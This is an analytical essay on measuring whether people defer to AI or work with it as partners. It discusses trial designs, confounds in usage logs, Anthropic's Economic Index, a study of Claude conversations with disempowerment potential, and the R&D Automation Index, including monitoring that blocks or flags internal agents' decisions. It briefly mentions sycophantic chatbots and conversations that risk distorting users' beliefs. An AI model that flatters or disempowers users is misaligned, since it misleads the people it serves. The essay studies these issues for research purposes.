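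This is a real improvement, and the exchange looked more like partnership than a single recommendation does. But the AI alone scored 90 per cent, which was not significantly different from the scores of the clinicians who worked with it, so the trial gives no evidence of complementarity. The order also made no significant difference to accuracy, which does not support the idea that people should commit themselves first. The second group's lower score may be due to chance, and a hospital might accept a small loss of accuracy to keep its doctors in practice.

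The Anthropic trial is of little help here. Three of the 50 analysts who used an agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who worked without one. The median time was 65 minutes with an agent and 90 without. But the 11 had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average, so Mediafax rightly warns against attributing the whole difference to the agent. Still, the comparison suggests that analysts can follow an agent's preferences on open choices while making fewer outright mistakes.

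### Randomising the argument as well as the lean

Researchers could distinguish deference from partnership by adding a second coin flip to the Anthropic design. The first flip would still set which option the agent favours, and the second would set whether its argument is sound or flawed. The agent should sway people equally with either kind of argument if they defer, but less with a flawed argument if they work as partners.

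If the choice is how to compare farms, for example, the agent in the sound condition might argue that difference-in-differences removes lasting differences in soil quality. In the flawed condition, it might argue only that many published papers use the method, which is true but is very weak evidence that the method suits these farms. It could make the same weak argument for the other method. The sound and flawed arguments would need the same length, tone and apparent confidence, and independent statisticians would have to confirm beforehand that the sound one was much better.

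The following numbers are made up. They show the share of analysts who choose option A in each condition.

| Made-up case | Agent favours A | Agent favours B | Effect of the lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference, sound argument | 86% | 14% | 72 points |
| Deference, flawed argument | 86% | 14% | 72 points |
| Partnership, sound argument | 86% | 14% | 72 points |
| Partnership, flawed argument | 58% | 42% | 16 points |

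Deference and partnership give identical results when the arguments are sound, as they were in the Anthropic trial. A useful measure is therefore the effect of the lean with sound arguments minus its effect with flawed ones. In the made-up case, this difference is 0 points for deference and 56 points for partnership.

An agent's lean could still affect partners, because its good record is also evidence, and this could explain the remaining 16 points. The lean might even push people toward the other option if a bad argument made them suspicious enough.

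If sound and flawed arguments had the same effect on the analysts, the result would be harder to interpret. The analysts might be deferring, or they might be trying to weigh the arguments and missing the flaws. To distinguish these, the researchers could later show them the same arguments without the recommendations and ask which are sound. An analyst who can identify a flawed argument in this test, but followed it when it came from the agent, was probably deferring. Another group could receive the agent's recommendation without an argument, which would show how much influence the recommendation has by itself.

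An argument's soundness also doesn't depend on whether it matches what someone already thinks. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how people's reliance on an adviser depends on whether its decision and its reasoning match their own. An analyst who rejects every unfamiliar argument would be as poor a partner as one who accepts them all. The test would therefore need some sound arguments that the analysts had not thought of and some flawed ones that they would be inclined to agree with.

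An average could hide a mixture of people. If half the analysts in the made-up case deferred and half were partners, the agent's lean would have an average effect of 44 points when its arguments were flawed, which would look as though everyone deferred somewhat. To tell the two groups apart, researchers would need many choices from each analyst. They would also need to keep flawed arguments rare, because an analyst who has caught the agent in three bad arguments will start to doubt the good ones.

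The trial would need to be larger than the original. With 200 choices divided among the four conditions, the uncertainty would be around plus or minus 24 points, even if every choice were independent. A trial of that size could detect a difference of 56 points but would miss one of 15, which is about what we would expect if most people defer most of the time and occasionally notice that an argument is bad.

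## What evidence would show that the relationship has changed

Even with a second coin flip, a trial like the one with 50 analysts measures only how people treat an AI adviser at one point in time. A claim that the relationship has changed means that the same kind of person, doing the same kind of task, now relates to the AI differently.

Suppose someone claims that the doctors in a hospital used to copy a program's diagnoses and now work them out with it. As evidence, they point out that the doctors accepted 90 per cent of the program's first answers in 2024 but only 75 per cent in 2026. Four other changes could explain the drop:

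- **New users.** The hospital hired experienced doctors who had always argued with such programs.
- **New tasks.** Doctors began to use the program for rare diseases as well as common ones.
- **A different model.** The supplier replaced the software, and the new version gives different answers.
- **A changed classifier.** The hospital changed its rule for sorting answers into accepted and rejected, and now counts an answer as accepted only if the doctor leaves every word of it alone.

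People may accept more of a model's answers because the model has improved, even if their habits stay the same. Suppose a doctor rejects half of a model's wrong answers and 5 per cent of its right ones. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time, she accepts 86 per cent of its answers. If a new version is right 95 per cent of the time, she accepts about 93 per cent. She is as good as before at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the increase could look like greater deference.

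But a new model can also change the relationship. If the old program ignored objections and the new one moves leukaemia up its list when the doctor mentions the bruising, the doctor and the program can now correct each other, even if she behaves as she always did. Researchers should therefore specify whether they are claiming that people have changed or only that people and AI now work together differently.

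People offer four main kinds of evidence for such claims, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New labels | Makers or users describe the AI differently | Whether anyone behaves differently |
| Self-reports | People feel or remember the relationship differently | Whether their conduct matches |
| Interaction logs | People and AI exchange different messages | Whether the users, tasks, model or classifier changed |
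| Experiments repeated over time | People respond differently to the same advice | Whether they do so in everyday work |

### Labels, surveys and the feeling of being a team

A company can rename its assistant a "teammate" without changing the software. A new label is better evidence that the relationship has changed when the design changes too, as it did when Quick Medical Reference replaced INTERNIST-1, but even then the label doesn't show what users do.

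Self-reports can reveal things that logs don't record, such as whether a doctor thought about the murmur before accepting a diagnosis. But people often misremember how they use AI, as most of the 52 people who donated their chat histories did. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described other problems with surveys when it reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had cited one about how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A survey about partnership would face the same difficulties, even if it were repeated a year later.

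Psychologists can make self-reports more reliable by developing a scale, a set of questions whose answers add up to a score. To measure perceived cooperativity, they might ask whether the AI adapted to the user's plans and helped when the user got stuck. To measure perceived teaming, they might ask whether the user felt part of a team with the AI. To validate a scale, researchers usually check that people answer related questions consistently and that scores correlate as expected with related measures, such as trust. They may also check that people give higher scores to a system designed to cooperate than to one that ignores them.

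A scale that passes these tests measures a feeling well. It could show that people feel more like teammates of their AI systems than they did two years ago, which is worth knowing if the feeling affects whether they enjoy their work. But the tests don't measure whether people who feel like part of a team catch more of the AI's mistakes. A sycophantic chatbot might score very well, because it adapts to the user's plans and never gets in the way. In the study of Alex Ivy, talk of "teammates" was not associated with finding the agent helpful.

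People's standards can also change between surveys. Someone who rated a chatbot's cooperation 4 out of 5 in 2024 might give the same chatbot a 2 after using better ones. Researchers could check for this by having people rate a recording of the old system in both surveys. To use a teaming scale as evidence of partnership, they would also need to show that higher scores predict better conduct, such as rejecting wrong advice while still accepting good advice.

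### How a change in tasks can look like a change in behaviour

Interaction logs avoid the problems of memory, but they introduce another, because a total can change when people start using AI for different things.

Suppose 60 per cent of chats about coding are collaborative, compared with 20 per cent of chats about personal matters. At first, a quarter of all chats are about coding. A year later, half are.

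| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Coding chats that are collaborative | 60% | 60% |
| Personal chats that are collaborative | 20% | 20% |
| Coding as a share of all chats | 25% | 50% |
| All chats that are collaborative | 30% | 40% |

The collaborative share rises from 30 to 40 per cent, although nobody behaves differently on either kind of task. A newspaper could still truthfully report that collaboration with AI has grown by a third.

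The total can even move in the opposite direction from people's behaviour. If the collaborative share fell to 50 per cent for coding and 15 per cent for personal chats, and coding grew in the same way, the total would still rise from 30 to 32.5 per cent.

In general, if w is a task's share of all chats and c is the share of chats on that task that are collaborative, then

total collaborative share = sum of (w × c) over all tasks.

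To find out whether conduct has changed, researchers can hold each w at its first-year value and let only the c's vary. In the table, this gives 30 per cent in both years. In the second example, it gives 23.75 per cent in the second year, which correctly shows a fall.

This correction works only if the categories are narrow enough. "Coding" might mean fixing one line in the first year and building a whole program in the second. Researchers can correct for new users in the same way, by holding the shares of beginners and experienced users fixed, but they can't correct for differences they haven't recorded. Following the same people over time is better, though people who stay in a study for two years may be unusually keen on AI.

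### Automation and augmentation in the Economic Index

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations into automation, where the AI does a task directly, and augmentation, where it works with a person and adds to what they can do. When the first edition came out, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the difference as one between fully delegating a task and "batting the ball back and forth", though he called such distinctions subtle (Axios, *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025).

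Augmentation covers conversations in which the user learns something, gets feedback or repeatedly revises a piece of work with Claude. Automation includes "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. The January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) gives the share of each for three months on Claude.ai, Claude's website and app.

| | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
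|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| Automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Directive conversations, within automation | 27% | 39% | 32% |

In August 2025, people appeared to be shifting from working with Claude to delegating to it. Three months later, about half of that change had reversed. Anthropic still thinks the underlying trend is towards automation, but slower than the August data suggested. With only three data points, it is hard to tell a trend from a fluctuation.

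A change in the amount of coding can't explain the reversal. Coding made up 36 per cent of Claude.ai use in the edition that covered August, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, and 34 per cent in November. If two in every hundred conversations switched from coding to something else, augmentation could rise by at most two points, and only if none of the coding conversations and all of their replacements counted as augmentation, but it rose by five. Anthropic describes the shift as broad-based across occupations, which is further evidence that a change in the mix of tasks didn't cause it, though tasks may have changed within each occupation.

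The other explanations are harder to rule out. Anthropic suggests that new features, including file creation and memory across conversations, may have encouraged more collaborative use. Claude was also gaining users quickly, and because the index samples conversations, it can't show whether the same people who delegated in August collaborated in November.

The mix of customers also affects measures of delegation. eWeek reports that nearly eight in ten business interactions were automated, largely because companies build Claude into software that runs without anyone typing. A total that combined business and personal use would show more delegation whenever businesses sent more traffic, even if individuals used Claude as before.

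Augmentation also includes uses that aren't partnership. The index counts a student who asks Claude to explain a concept and believes the answer, although this may be pure oracle use. It also counts a manager who has Claude rewrite an email six times, correcting it each time and never receiving an objection. The index is good evidence about how people divide work with Claude, but to learn whether people and Claude correct each other, researchers would have to look at what happened when they disagreed.

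### Authority projection and disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring deference. It examined about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the AI might disempower the user. In the paper's definition, people are disempowered when their beliefs become less accurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values.

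A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or does afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could plausibly lead to distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions. Claude Opus 4.5 rated conversations from "none" to "severe", and the researchers checked its ratings against human labels. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000.

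They also looked for authority projection, in which a person treats Claude as a definitive authority. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the severe form occurred in about 1 in 3,900 conversations, which would be roughly 385 in the whole collection. In these conversations, people treated Claude as a parent or a divine authority. Some called it "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions.

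The rate of authority projection does not measure how often people defer to AI. Even the mild form, at about 1 in 175, involves treating Claude as something like a mentor. A doctor who copied every diagnosis from Claude without expressing reverence would not show the severe form. Sharma and colleagues also distinguish deference from disempowerment, and note that deferring can be appropriate, as when children follow their parents' guidance.

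A single week can't show a trend, so Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations that users had shared by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In these, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out around then, but they say the cause of the rise is uncertain.

Perhaps people had fewer ordinary failures to complain about. Suppose users send feedback on 1,000 conversations, of which 500 are complaints about broken code and 20 (2 per cent) have disempowerment potential. If a better model halves the complaints about code, the same 20 conversations make up 2.7 per cent of the remaining 750, so their share rises by a third.

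The topics may have changed too. In the December sample, about 9.5 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had disempowerment potential, compared with almost none of those about software. The overall share would therefore rise if people became more comfortable discussing their relationships with Claude. Users also gave potentially disempowering conversations more thumbs-ups than usual, so the share could have risen if satisfied users became more willing to give one.

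The researchers applied the same kind of analysis to all the feedback, so a change in the classifier is unlikely to explain the result. This precaution is especially important for rare behaviour. If a new classifier wrongly flagged one more conversation in every 5,000, a rate of 1 in 3,900 would appear to rise by almost 80 per cent.

For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they couldn't follow users from month to month. The rise is a good reason to investigate further, and oracle use also increased among the 52 donors. But neither trend establishes that a given kind of user has become more deferential on a given kind of question.

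### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measuring how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate computing power. By the first measure, the R&D Automation Index, Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

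The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it does most of a task from beginning to end from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5.

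These levels measure delegation. Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model's training keeps failing. At AL3, she might tell Claude which logs to read and which settings to test. At AL4, she might ask it to find and fix the problem, then review the result herself. Claude does more of the work at AL4, but neither definition requires it to question her plan, or requires her to change her mind when it does. AL3 may therefore be what an earlier section called instruction, despite its name.

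Partnership could occur at either AL3 or AL4. At AL4, Claude might report that training is failing because the data is bad, and the researcher might challenge the evidence before agreeing to replace the data. Or she might accept the fix without reading it. The index would count both cases as work that Claude led. A move from AL3 to AL4 could even reduce partnership, if people who used to discuss each step now see only the finished work.

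Press coverage made the labels sound stronger. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) changed "leads" to "driven by", and reported that Claude also collaborates with staff on about 90 per cent of their work. But the figure of over 90 per cent includes the work that Claude leads, so the share at the "collaborates" level alone must be between 64 and 74 per cent. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) described the risk of AI moving from collaborating to leading by making more consequential decisions, such as choosing the direction of research. AL4 doesn't require AI to make such decisions, because someone who writes a high-level prompt has already decided what Claude should work on.

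It would help to know what supervision involves, including how often researchers send an agent's work back and how often an agent's objection leads a researcher to change the plan. According to Raj, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. Monitoring software blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions. It also flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people saw about 50 of the most serious. These figures bear on how Anthropic keeps its agents under control, but they don't measure how often work is sent back or plans change.

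The rise to 26 per cent may also have happened because cheap AI labour created new tasks. Suppose Claude led one of 100 tasks in February. If staff kept doing the other 99 as before and gave Claude 34 small new jobs they would never have done themselves, Claude would lead 35 of 134 tasks, or 26 per cent, even though staff had handed over none of their old work. An index with a fixed list of tasks and fixed weights would avoid this problem.

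The models also improved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on which AI systems had to reproduce published research from its code and data. They succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had effectively mastered it fifteen months later. A researcher who has always delegated whatever an AI could do reliably would delegate far more by August 2026, even if her attitude hadn't changed. Finally, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so outsiders would want the same version of the rater used for both February and August, along with ratings by people who don't work for the company.

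METR, an outside evaluator, spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data from Anthropic and interviewing its staff. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI was much of the reason. This makes it more believable that Claude's role has grown, but it doesn't show whether staff work with Claude as a partner or defer to it. A team could double its speed either by arguing productively with Claude or by approving whatever it produces.

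METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check such claims. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and even people who saw the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

An increase from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is so large that new tasks and a change in the ratings are unlikely to account for all of it. Most likely, Anthropic's staff now delegate much more to Claude. The index was not designed to measure whether they also work with it more as a partner.

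### Running the same experiment twice

Repeating an experiment over time can separate changes in people from changes in the model. Suppose researchers give a group of doctors a model's advice in 2026, some of it wrong, and the doctors reject 20 per cent of the wrong answers. In 2028, the researchers recruit doctors with similar experience and give them the same cases. They randomly assign half to receive the exact advice recorded in 2026 and half to receive advice from a 2028 model. If the doctors given the 2026 advice rejected a clearly different share of the wrong answers, that would suggest people had changed, while a difference between the two halves would suggest an effect of the newer model.

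| Wrong answers rejected | Advice recorded in 2026 | Advice from the 2028 model |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors in 2026 | 20% | Not available |
| Doctors in 2028, if the doctors have changed | 40% | 40% |
| Doctors in 2028, if only the model has changed | 20% | 40% |

If doctors in 2028 reject twice as many of the same wrong AI answers as they did in 2026, they have probably become either better at noticing errors or more suspicious of AI in general. To tell which, researchers also need to measure how often doctors reject right answers. If that rate was 7 per cent in 2026 and is still 7 per cent in 2028, the doctors have become more discerning. If it has risen to 27 per cent, the main change is that they trust the AI less.

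The last row is more ambiguous. The 2028 model might show its uncertainty more clearly, which would help doctors catch its mistakes, or the mistakes themselves might be more obvious. Researchers would need to compare mistakes that are equally hard to spot before concluding that the model had improved the relationship.

Recorded advice can't reply to objections, so this design tests only the doctor's side. To test the AI's side, researchers could give both models the same cases and the same scripted objections. Some objections would include new evidence, such as the patient's bruising, and others would contain only insistence. Studying live conversations with the old model would require keeping it running, which may be impossible once a company retires it. However, researchers can save a copy if the developer has released the model for download.

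Testing some of the same doctors twice is also useful. New recruits might differ from the first group in ways nobody measured, and returning doctors might remember that the experiment contained planted errors. If results shifted by a similar amount among new and returning doctors, neither problem would be a likely explanation.

Even a careful experiment might not reflect ordinary work. Doctors who know that researchers are watching may check more than they would at the end of a night shift. To support a claim about everyday practice, researchers therefore also need logs, ideally from the same hospital and the same two periods.

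### The minimum a convincing study would report

A study that claims a changed relationship should report at least the following:

- **The claim.** Who is supposed to treat which AI differently, on what tasks, and whether the change is in the people, the AI or both. The researchers should write down beforehand what result would count as no change.
- **The users.** How many people took part at each time, how many were the same people, and how the newcomers differed.
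- **The tasks.** Results for each kind of task, and a total that holds the mix of tasks fixed.
- **The model.** Which version people used at each time, and how they responded to the same advice at both.
- **The classifier.** Results from one set of definitions and one version of the rating software for the whole period, with a human check on samples from the beginning and the end.
- **Conduct in disagreements.** How often people rejected wrong advice and right advice, how often they changed their minds for a good argument and for a bad one, and how often the AI changed its answer for evidence and for mere pressure.
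- **The uncertainty.** A range for the size of the change, from a sample large enough to detect it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent in the rejection of wrong advice, researchers would need about 290 people at each time, each responding to one wrong answer. If they waited for an AI that is wrong 5 per cent of the time to make those mistakes naturally, they would need nearly 6,000 answers at each time, so they would probably have to plant the errors.
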